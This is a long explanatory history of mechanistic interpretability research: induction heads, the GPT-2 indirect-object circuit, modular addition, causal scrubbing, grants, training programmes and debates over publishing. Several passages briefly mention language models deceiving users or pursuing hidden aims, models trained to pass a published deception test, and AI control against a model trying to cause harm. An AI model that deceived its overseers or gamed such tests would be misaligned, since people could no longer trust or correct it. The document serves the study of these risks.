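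The team followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the advantage at the 500th token rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never formed them and never learned much from context. In the larger models, the change improved the completion of "Dursleys" but worsened the prediction of the first "Mrs Potter", a mistake that induction would cause because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs".

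Induction heads and in-context learning might have developed together because of a common cause, such as a new ability to combine heads of any kind across layers, so Olsson and colleagues tested the link by altering models. In some, they changed the architecture so that each key could mix the present token with the previous one, making a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models with this change did learn from context, and deeper ones began to do so earlier in training. The team also removed individual attention heads from trained models, more than 50,000 times in all. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

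They did not remove heads from their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and for these they had only about 15 snapshots of the training process. Instead they looked at examples. A head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching words of a sentence in English, French and German. Another recognised patterns such as "a month followed by an animal", with about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but a few chosen heads can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning they produce. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

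| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The rating for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models seems generous, since the claim rests largely on the resemblance between the training curves of large and small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided some of the missing evidence by removing all induction heads from three language models. On a task that required learning token sequences from context, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the model with 3 billion parameters did far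 worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random made little difference. However, the sequences were artificial, and learning them is the kind of task on which induction heads should matter most.

Other researchers have studied why induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these accounted for the induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the length of the text.

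### Activation patching and the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a complete language model, with MLPs and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, a philanthropically funded AI safety non-profit.

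The team's main tool was activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input to see which components cause a behaviour. Wang and colleagues removed the information they were studying by using a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice and no answer was correct. They ran the model on this sentence and saved the activations, then reran the original sentence with one attention head's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the gap between the two logits shrank, that head was carrying information about the names. If the gap stayed at 3.56, the head probably wasn't, or another head had made up for the loss.

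Patching a head changes everything that later heads calculate from it, which makes it hard to tell a direct effect from an indirect one. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching. They held all the other heads at their original values and let the change reach only a chosen destination. They began with the heads that directly affected the output, then looked for heads that affected those, and so worked back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

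| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same job by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
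| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Make the name they attend to less likely |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

Most of the circuit follows a procedure that a person might write down: list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. The negative name movers don't fit this procedure, and Wang and colleagues guessed that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The induction heads were also a surprise, since here they point to a position in the sentence instead of copying a token.

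The researchers could also say what kind of signal turns the name movers away from "John". It might carry the name itself or the position where the name first occurred. They patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences where one or both pieces of information were reversed, and found that the gap between the logits was roughly

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

In the formula, position and name each equal 1 when the information is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and name equals 0 when it is random. Position has more than twice the weight of name. With both reversed, the formula predicts a gap of −3.30, and the measured gap was −3.16. The model then favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

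The team discovered the backup heads by accident. When they removed all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Removal alone would therefore have made the name movers seem unimportant. Wang and colleagues suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

They scored the whole circuit by replacing every head outside it with its average activation over the sentences with three names. The circuit's logit gap came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that an explanation includes everything that matters. The team also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both equally if the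 circuit is complete. It did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst case found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full model's original logit gap.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which ran as normal throughout. GPT-2 small could still do the task when the researchers removed any one MLP other than the first, but not when they removed all the later ones together.

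Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting repeated names, mentioning Mary a second time should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. With the second mention, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. They acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit. A later statistical study, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested several published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections had little effect in two of them.

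### A complete account of modular addition

Researchers came closest to fully reverse engineering a network when they studied a much smaller one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Neel Nanda, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the transformer framework, did this work as an independent researcher.

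The network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. From the angles for a and b it works out the sine and cosine of their sum, using the identities taught in school trigonometry. It then gives each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as well. The network uses five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, because every wave peaks there, while the next number up scores about −2.

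The researchers found this pattern in the weights and activations. Their explanation also passed a stricter test than most explanations of neural networks have. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%, so the network's other computations slightly hurt its performance.

The result also explained grokking, a sudden jump from memorised answers to a general solution. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data before it could add the rest. Nanda and colleagues measured its performance at each stage using only the five frequencies. They found that the circuit had grown steadily from about the 1,400th pass, while the jump came later, when the pressure towards small weights removed the memorised answers. This was hopeful for AI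 safety, since a sudden change in behaviour might have gradual causes that people could monitor. But the researchers knew which frequencies to follow only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

Follow-up studies complicated the claim of universality. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers who changed the training settings got different circuits for the same addition task, and simple networks without attention used many more frequencies than transformers did. If circuits differ even on a task this simple, a catalogue of circuits for language models would need to allow for much variation.

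### Causal scrubbing

Each of these studies checked its explanation in its own way, while Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offered a general test. Researchers write their explanation as a diagram of what each component computes. They then swap activations between inputs in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

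Suppose a model receives three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher believes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C does nothing relevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation should be interchangeable with its activation for (8, 0, 4), since the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation for any other input. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once, choosing the replacements at random and working back from the output to the input. If A also depends on the third number, the swaps will scramble that information and performance will drop.

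Earlier tests usually set a component's activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research objected that this can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so performance may fall for reasons unrelated to the explanation being tested. Replacing the activation with one from another real input avoids much of this problem.

The team applied the test to induction heads in a two-layer model, using text where induction was likely to help. The standard account, in which the queries and values come from the tokens themselves and the keys from the previous token, recovered only 35% of the performance. The team then expanded the account to let the head match three tokens in a row and use several more routes through the first layer, which raised the figure to 86%. The two-head mechanism for A B A is real, but it is a minor part of how induction works even in a very small model.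 For a model that checks whether brackets balance, the team's complete explanation recovered 72%.

A high score does not prove an explanation correct either. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a component detects. It can also give too high a score to an explanation that omits components working against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. The percentages are hard to interpret, and one of the researchers wrote a few months later that their biggest regret was having thought they knew what the numbers meant.

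Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both causal scrubbing and the indirect-object study, later judged that causal scrubbing's main contribution had been its negative results. By that test, the explanation of the indirect-object circuit was, in Shlegeris's word, "mediocre". Redwood Research gave up interpretability within months, partly because of such findings. Few others adopted the test, which Shlegeris attributed to the effort of setting it up, a lack of interest in such checks, and the fact that "it makes your explanations look bad". Another researcher replied that the account of modular addition, which came from a network trained only on that task, had held up quite well under a version of the test.

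### Why small models and narrow tasks became the standard

Wang and colleagues chose their task because it involved real language and they could think of a simple procedure to solve it. They compared such cases to the model organisms of biology, where close study of one species teaches lessons about others. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists several practical reasons for still using the same task: its single-token answer is easy to score, templates make it possible to vary one thing at a time, and researchers can compare their results with published findings. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls modular addition a "canonical problem" because it is simple to state but leads to surprisingly complex learning. Both tasks need little computing power, so students and independent researchers can work on them.

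The indirect-object circuit is so familiar that an AI system that appears to discover it may be repeating what it has read. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists individual heads by number, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Researchers shared a set of tasks, but *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a history of this kind of research, found that most studies still used improvised evaluations, which made progress hard to measure.

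Nobody had yet shown that the approach would work on much larger models. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that some of the heads driving its answer attended to neither name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism. The MLPs of language models remained largely unexplained. Nanda and colleagues thought that larger models would require automated analysis, because their own analysis had taken so much manual work.

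These tasks also did not address the main safety question. In each case the researchers already knew what the model was doing and could score it from the outside, and they were trying to find out how it did it. An auditor looking for deception would not know in advance whether there was any. Activation patching also requires two inputs that differ only in the property under study. The researchers could make such a pair for the sentences about Mary and John by changing the names, but they had no comparable way to make one for a model's hidden aims.

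## 2021 to 2024: grants and training programmes

Redwood Research, where most of the indirect-object team worked, relied on grants, mainly from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which supports AI safety research. In October 2021, a year before the indirect-object study appeared, Open Philanthropy published a *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. It offered up to $1 million over up to two years to anyone with a suitable project, whether they worked in a university, in a company or alone.

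Applicants could choose among four subjects: measuring risks, improving the feedback people give to models, making AI truthful, and interpretability. Open Philanthropy hoped interpretability would help with networks that behave well on their training data but pursue an unwanted aim elsewhere. Applicants described their project in two to five pages, covering the planned experiments, what they might learn from them, and how the result would reduce the danger from AI. Open Philanthropy advised them to devote most of the space to the first two points, but warned that it would examine the third critically. Even academics who had never written about catastrophic risk therefore had to connect their project to it, at least briefly.

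### What Olah asked for

Chris Olah, the best-known interpretability researcher, wrote the interpretability section that outside applicants worked from. He was also building up Anthropic's interpretability team at the time. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the request, posted the section themselves on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, so as not to commit Olah to answering comments (Bergal and Beckstead 2021, *Interpretability*). They did not say whether he would help choose among the applications.

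The goal was to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had thought to test for. Olah reasoned that developers can find the problems they anticipate by testing, and can probably fix them with feedback. Software engineers rely on reading code to find the problems they don't anticipate, and Olah wanted a way to do the same with weights. As evidence that this could work, he cited a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text. Researchers had found neurons in it for personal attributes such as pregnancy, religion and mental health, while most work on bias looked only at a few categories such as race and gender.

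Olah required the method to work on standard networks, offer a plausible path to understanding them completely, and not need effort that rises steeply as models grow. It also had to be able to find algorithms that the researcher had not assumed in advance, which seems to rule out ordinary probes. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a looser account of the whole.

Olah asked several questions of special interest for safety: where language models store facts, what determines whether they produce true or false statements, how they learn from context, and to what extent they represent the beliefs and emotions of people in a conversation. He also asked whether a model was deliberately deceiving its users, and offered two possible definitions of deliberate deception. In the weaker one, the model represents a statement as false but produces it anyway. In the stronger one,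 it also represents another participant in the conversation and aims to persuade them of the falsehood.

The long-term target was a complete account of any modern network, and Olah proposed three ways to judge whether someone had one:

- They can say what every neuron does and show, layer by layer, that the weights turn the features of one layer into the features claimed for the next.
- They can explain every weight. For example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive only at the bottom, because that is where cars have wheels.
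- They can write the weights by hand, using only their theory of how the network works.

Researchers had roughly met all three for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the image classifier from *Zoom In*. That circuit had about 50,000 parameters and was the largest anyone had reverse engineered. GPT-2 small has more than 2,000 times as many. Olah estimated that researchers had explained about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, and he knew of no other network that came close.

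Olah suggested two ways to narrow the gap. One was to look for regularities, such as the many early vision neurons that are rotated or rescaled versions of one another. Explaining one of these neurons explains the others, which can simplify a circuit by a factor of up to 50. The other was to find the part of a model that matters for safety and ignore most of the rest. Nobody had found such a part, but he imagined a researcher reporting that social reasoning took place in 0.1% of a language model and that any attempt to mislead people would show up there.

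### The grants that followed

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, gives a total of $16,604,737 for all four subjects in the latest version of its record, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. The record names 24 people, including six interpretability recipients, all at universities: David Bau, Yonatan Belinkov, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse. It doesn't give individual amounts, so interpretability's share of the money can't be calculated from it.

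The list has also changed. Open Philanthropy's earlier version gave a total of $14,459,002 and named Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, both without an institution, alongside Bau and the others. MacDiarmid later built the probes for models trained to write insecure code. The current version names neither, although both versions say only that the recipients "include" the people listed. Counting the names in the current version will probably underestimate how much of the money went to people outside universities.

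At least some of the recipients had worked on interpretability for years. Belinkov, for example, had written *Probing Classifiers*, the 2021 review of that method. The grant may have paid for more students or larger experiments, but it did not bring these researchers to the subject.

### Redwood takes up interpretability and drops it

Redwood began its first research project in mid-2021 with about six staff. The project tried to make a classifier that people could not trick, and was unrelated to interpretability. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.42 million that year in four general-support grants, which left it free to choose its research subjects.

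Redwood Research added interpretability to its work in late 2021. Buck Shlegeris, one of its leaders, and Greenblatt say in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that Anthropic had shared drafts of its unpublished work on transformers, and the subject looked promising. Shlegeris also thought it suited his mathematical strengths. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Redwood often consulted, considered the plan reasonable. Funding contributed less directly. Redwood planned to double its technical staff every six months because funding was plentiful and many talented people wanted to work on AI safety. By mid-2022 it had about 20 people, including interns.

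In October 2022 Redwood Research advertised REMIX, a research programme in Berkeley for 30 to 50 participants that would last at least a month. Participants would explain behaviours of a language model, probably GPT-2 small. Redwood offered to pay for their time, housing and travel, and did not expect experience in interpretability. In the first week they would learn Redwood's software and reproduce findings about induction heads. They would then apply causal scrubbing, Redwood's test of explanations, to induction heads and to the model that checks brackets, and end the week with some of the indirect-object results. After that they would do their own research in small groups.

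Redwood thought this had only recently become feasible. It had expected research by so many people to be unreliable without an agreed standard of evidence, and it now planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious work. But Shlegeris warned in the advertisement that researchers had picked behaviours they expected to be easy to explain, which he compared to searching only under a streetlight.

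Ryan Greenblatt, another of Redwood's leaders, had studied a less convenient problem, how small language models choose between "is" and "was". This choice accounts for a relatively large part of a model's loss, and almost anything in the preceding text can affect it. Greenblatt rewrote models of two to four layers as a sum of terms, starting with the effects of single words and then adding the combined effects of two or more. He then read large amounts of web text to see what each term did. He found many small rules. For instance, a capitalised word might get slightly more attention, while another term partly cancelled the effect. He could not find a simple way to write the rules down, or to reproduce the model's predictions without training another model. Most of this work remains unpublished. Greenblatt says the results may not fully transfer to larger models, though he suspects that size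 mostly doesn't help.

In December 2022, during a week's break in the programme, Shlegeris wondered whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much effort. He and Greenblatt had also been asking which safety problems could be solved only by using a model's internals. For most of these problems, the sensible first project did not involve the kind of explanations Redwood had been producing. In 2023 they began to compare internal methods with the simplest alternatives, and then moved to AI control, which aims to prevent a model from causing serious harm even if the model is trying to do so. Some staff left because they preferred interpretability, and others because their projects were going badly. Redwood had four full-time employees when it wrote its first paper on control.

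Shlegeris and Greenblatt now think Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all. They gave this account several years later, after building their reputations on a different approach, so it may make the change seem more inevitable than it was. However, the REMIX advertisement already included the streetlight warning and mentioned the "is" and "was" results, so the doubts existed at the time. Greenblatt also worries that Redwood has since become too reluctant to attempt ambitious research.

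Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10.7 million in August 2022, before Redwood moved away from interpretability, and another $5.3 million in 2023. Both grants were for general support, and Redwood did not need to stay in interpretability to keep its main funder.

### University grants and public money

After the April 2022 award, Open Philanthropy gave Bau's group at Northeastern University $562,128 in November 2022 for research on interpreting large language models. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University large language model interpretability research 2024* lists a further award of $1,095,017 for the same purpose, almost twice as much and also over two years.

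A much smaller grant funded Sam Marks's postdoctoral post in Bau's laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* listed the grant at $116,072 in September 2023, and Good Ventures later listed it at $72,062. Marks later joined Anthropic and worked on exercises in which investigators look for problems that colleagues have hidden in a model. Public records rarely connect a grant to a named person's later safety work, as they do here, though they cannot show what Marks would have done without the post.

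The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, often to individuals. The ARM Fund's grant record *Jessica Rumbelow* lists $195,000, awarded in April 2023, to start an interpretability organisation. The ARM Fund is an offshoot of the Long-Term Future Fund created after the award, so the money probably came from the older fund. Rumbelow planned to automate interpretability methods for many kinds of model and to support long-term research by selling commercial applications.

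The largest grant specifically for interpretability came from the US National Science Foundation, which gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform on which researchers can run large language models and examine their internal computations. Universities had no such facility. Researchers can study GPT-2 small on modest equipment, but a model hundreds of times larger needs computers that few academic groups can afford, and companies rarely let outsiders see their models' activations.

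| Recipient | Year | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 2021 | $9,420,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Projects from the 2021 request | 2022 | $16,604,737 | AI alignment research in all four subjects | Good Ventures |
| Redwood Research | 2022 | $10,700,000 | General support for 18 months | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern (David Bau) | 2022 | $562,128 | Interpreting large language models, two years | Open Philanthropy |
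| Redwood Research | 2023 | $5,300,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| EleutherAI (Nora Belrose) | 2023 | $2,642,273 | Interpretability research and hiring, four years | Open Philanthropy |
| Jessica Rumbelow | 2023 | $195,000 | Starting an interpretability organisation | ARM Fund |
| Northeastern (Sam Marks) | 2023 | $72,062 | Postdoctoral post in mechanistic interpretability | Good Ventures |
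| Harvard (Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas) | 2024 | $1,000,000 | Whether language models represent their users and themselves, two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern (David Bau) | 2024 | $1,095,017 | Interpreting large language models, two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Atticus Geiger) | 2024 | $737,000 | Research, open course materials and mentoring, two years | Open Philanthropy |
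| Northeastern | 2024 | $9,000,000 | National Deep Inference Fabric | NSF |

The philanthropic grants in the table that were specifically for interpretability total about $6.3 million, less than the single government grant. This comparison leaves out the interpretability part of the 2022 round and whatever Redwood spent on interpretability from its general funds. Including either could reverse the result.

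### Interpretability's share of safety grants

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for 2024 by subject, including evaluations, interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting and field building, and then groups the subjects into larger clusters. The grants totalled $28 million, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. The author sorted the grants mostly by their names and acknowledged that the sorting contained errors.

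If the figures are roughly right, interpretability received at most the remaining 32%, or about $9 million, which also covered every other subject. The three Open Philanthropy grants for 2024 in the table add up to $2.8 million, which would be about 10% of the total. That 10% is rough, because the total may not include all three grants and the table may be missing some interpretability grants. General support for an organisation such as Redwood does not fit these categories well.

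Most of the evaluation grants came from a separate call for proposals on benchmarks for language models, and that call had a large effect on how the year's money was divided. The 2024 share is therefore a misleading guide to how much Open Philanthropy valued interpretability, or to the shares in other years.

### How newcomers learned the subject

In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda recalled that the field once had about five people and that a newcomer could become a leading researcher within a year. He estimated that it had grown to 30 to 50 people by the time of the interview. Both figures were offhand estimates, but they suggest that a course or a piece of software could make a difference by reaching a small number of people.

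Nanda, who had moved to Google DeepMind after the modular-addition study, did much of the teaching himself. He recorded a video explaining Anthropic's paper on a mathematical framework for transformers. It was popular, and several people told him that they had understood the paper only after watching it. He made more videos, often as conversations with other researchers. In late 2022 he also published a glossary, a guide to first steps and *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that sorted possible projects by topic and difficulty, so beginners could start on one without first having to work out which questions were open.

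In 2022 Nanda also released TransformerLens, a free library that made activation patching easier. Patching requires access to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that ordinary programs for running language models calculate and discard. TransformerLens loads a public model such as GPT-2 small, saves the activations from every layer and lets the user replace any of them during a run, so a patching experiment takes a few lines of code. Redwood had built powerful tools of its own for the same purpose and used them to train the REMIX participants.

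Organised courses taught the same material. In December 2021, Redwood ran a three-week machine-learning bootcamp in Berkeley for about 40 people interested in AI safety. Shlegeris believes that perhaps a majority of those who attended Redwood's bootcamps now work in the field. ARENA, a later programme in London, is similar. Its free online exercises have students build a transformer, find induction heads with TransformerLens, and reproduce researchers' earlier results on two narrow tasks, indirect-object identification and modular addition.

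The main route from exercises to original research was MATS, which pairs participants with experienced mentors, runs seminars and introduces them to other researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $1,240,840 for the programme's fourth group, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*, a copy of an Open Philanthropy record. Because MATS covers many safety subjects, a tally of interpretability grants would not include this money. By the end of 2024 MATS was training more than 100 people a year, and Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* credits graduates of MATS and similar programmes with contributions to interpretability, among other subjects.

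Nanda mentored nine people at once through MATS. One project extended his analysis of modular addition to permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of objects, to find out whether different networks learn the same algorithm. Mentors could therefore influence which questions people studied, even when the grants that paid for MATS specified no subject.

### Were the projects cheap, quick and easy to assess?

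Interpretability may have grown because beginners could do it. A project on GPT-2 small needs little computing power, and Olah recommended studying new features and circuits as a first project because it carried "comparatively low research risk", meaning that a careful researcher could count on finding something interesting. Redwood Research made a similar argument to REMIX applicants. A researcher can change one component of a neural network, keep everything else fixed and repeat the experiment as often as necessary, which isn't possible with most things scientists study.

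There is also some evidence that convenience mattered more than the funder's preferences. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in proposals for scaling interpretability to larger models, but REMIX focused on GPT-2 small, and the standard exercises used that model or smaller ones. Some researchers defended this choice on its merits. Christiano, commenting on the request, was especially keen on work that examined small parts of models without worrying too much about scale. Students with only one graphics card, however, had little choice about model size.

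The claim that interpretability projects were easy to assess is harder to defend. A reader can quickly see that a paper on a circuit has a clear question, an intervention and a numerical result, but cannot so easily tell whether its explanation is correct. Well-known explanations had scored badly under causal scrubbing. Greenblatt pointed out that researchers often show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour without checking how much of the behaviour it accounts for. If ease of assessment helped the field grow, it was probably because people could easily tell when a project was finished.

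Low cost also does not explain why people chose interpretability over other cheap subjects, such as behavioural tests of chatbots, which need only prompts and a way to score the answers. Nanda was instead drawn by how little anyone understood about such important systems, by how few people were working on them, and by the structure he found when he looked inside, which he called "so pretty". Grant records do not show that appeal, or the wish to prevent an AI catastrophe that had first led him to consider alignment.

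### Which came first, interest or money

The dates suggest that researchers' interest in interpretability came before the funding. Olah's group published *Feature Visualization* in 2017 and *Zoom In* in March 2020, while its members worked at technology companies. Open Philanthropy's request for proposals came in October 2021 and used Olah's description of the subject. The earliest grants in the table went to Redwood, which then began interpretability work because of Anthropic's drafts. Readers of LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, also preferred the subject. In Bergal's index of the request, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, the interpretability section has 61 points, against 42 for truthful AI and 22 for each of the other two. But some of those votes may have come later, and voting for a post doesn't show that a reader would change career to work on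 the subject.

Successful research then attracted more money. The Longtermism Fund, which pools donations, gave $110,000 to Wattenberg and Viégas at Harvard. Giving What We Can's explanation of the grant, *AI interpretability research at Harvard University*, cites *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study Wattenberg had contributed to, which examines how networks pack several features into one neuron. Open Philanthropy followed with $1 million for the same researchers in January 2024. Bau's grants fit this pattern too, since each came after earlier support for similar work.

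Funding also drew people to interpretability, mostly through training and jobs. Redwood's general funding allowed it to hire researchers for a subject it had just discovered and to pay dozens of beginners to try it. Geiger's grant covered course materials and mentoring as well as research. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for training programmes, it listed a two-week bootcamp in mechanistic interpretability as an example of what it might fund. Such programmes probably brought more people into the field, and sooner, than papers and videos would have. How many would have come anyway is unknown, because neither the funders nor the programmes compared the people they supported with similar people who received nothing.

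More money would not necessarily have produced more research. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of qualified grantmakers had held back its spending. When his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. Such a funder needs researchers with worked-out ideas, and by 2024 the interpretability field had been training such researchers for several years. Open Philanthropy's next broad request for proposals, in 2025, set aside roughly $40 million for 21 research areas.

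## 2021 to 2024: where results were published and how two research communities met

Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only meetings, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. It rarely reached academic conferences, and many academics who had studied the internals of language models for years did not know that the mechanistic interpretability community existed.

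### From *Distill* to a company website

*Distill*, the online journal that published *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In*, had been a partial exception. It ran from 2016 to 2021 and specialised in articles with interactive diagrams. Outside reviewers assessed submissions, and readers could raise objections afterwards. Moderators could display serious objections that the author hadn't answered in the article's margin.

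The editors of *Distill* stopped accepting new work in July 2021. *Distill Hiatus* (2021), which Chris Olah helped to draft, attributes the decision to burnout. The editors were volunteers. On early articles, they often spent 50 hours or more improving someone else's diagrams and prose, then had to decide whether to accept the article. Critics also accused the journal of promoting its own editors, so the editors held back several of their own articles.

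The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's original purpose, which was to win academic credit for explanations and interactive articles. They thought that open-minded institutions gave credit for good work wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones ignored *Distill* anyway. They accepted that peer review can catch errors, give junior researchers feedback and make rival groups answer each other's criticism. But they doubted that journals did this well enough to be worth the effort, and they expected most authors to publish their own papers in future. Four years later, Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) found no successor to the journal.

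Olah's team at Anthropic followed this advice in December 2021 with a website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which says the team would previously have submitted its work to *Distill*. The site kept *Distill*'s interactive diagrams and added software, exercises and videos. By September 2024 it had also published ten short collections of minor findings, the first in May 2023. These let outsiders see work that would otherwise have stayed inside the company. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asked readers to treat the findings like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and noted that some were too small ever to become a paper.

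However, readers had to take more of this work on trust, because Anthropic decided what to release and no outside editor could insist on a missing comparison or citation. The *Distill* editors preferred informal review, in which authors ask colleagues for comments before publication. This is quick because the authors have a reason to hurry it along. But they also pick the reviewers, usually people they know, who may have missed the same earlier work as the authors did.

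Forums were faster still, and a reader could post a counterexample the same day, but they were worse for keeping a record. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes replications, criticisms and failed experiments scattered across forum posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private messages. Someone outside those conversations could easily read a paper without learning that others had found a problem with it.

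### The argument over whether to publish at all

Some researchers thought even a forum post was too public. They feared that a better understanding of networks could also help people build more powerful ones, bringing forward the dangers that interpretability was supposed to reduce. The best-known discussion is a LessWrong post by Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* Two papers on improving AI systems had cited Anthropic's study of induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this. According to a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, the post also grew out of alarm on Twitter about H3, a new network design that some safety researchers blamed on interpretability.

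Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways interpretability might speed up AI development: its findings might improve models directly, its findings might give designers ideas, and its tools might help designers see sooner whether a change had worked. They knew of very few such gains beyond the two papers, but this didn't reassure them much because interpretability had not done much for safety either. They expected its usefulness for both purposes to grow together. They also worried that developers might train models to pass a published test for deception, making the test useless.

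But Hobbhahn and Chan also listed several benefits of openness. Safety probably needs many people who can build on each other's work, and newcomers can't see privately shared documents. Researchers take more care over work that others will check. Academics need publications for their careers, and universities seldom count blog posts as research. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended publishing low-risk findings widely, such as one more example of a circuit, and showing fundamental insights to a few trusted people first. It is hard to tell these two kinds of finding apart. They expected a few findings to have most of the effect, good or bad, so several harmless publications would not show that the next one was safe.

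The post included replies from other researchers, who disagreed widely:

- Lucius, who gave only a first name, thought that safety required understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone with that understanding could probably build much stronger models too, so researchers should set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them.
- Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a large community that shared everything internally, released nothing, and promised not to use its findings to make AI more capable.
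- Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making networks more interpretable often make them perform worse. He thought that research too dangerous to publish was often not worth doing.
- Neel Nanda was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". He thought it mattered more what people chose to study, and that beginners worried about publishing far too much.

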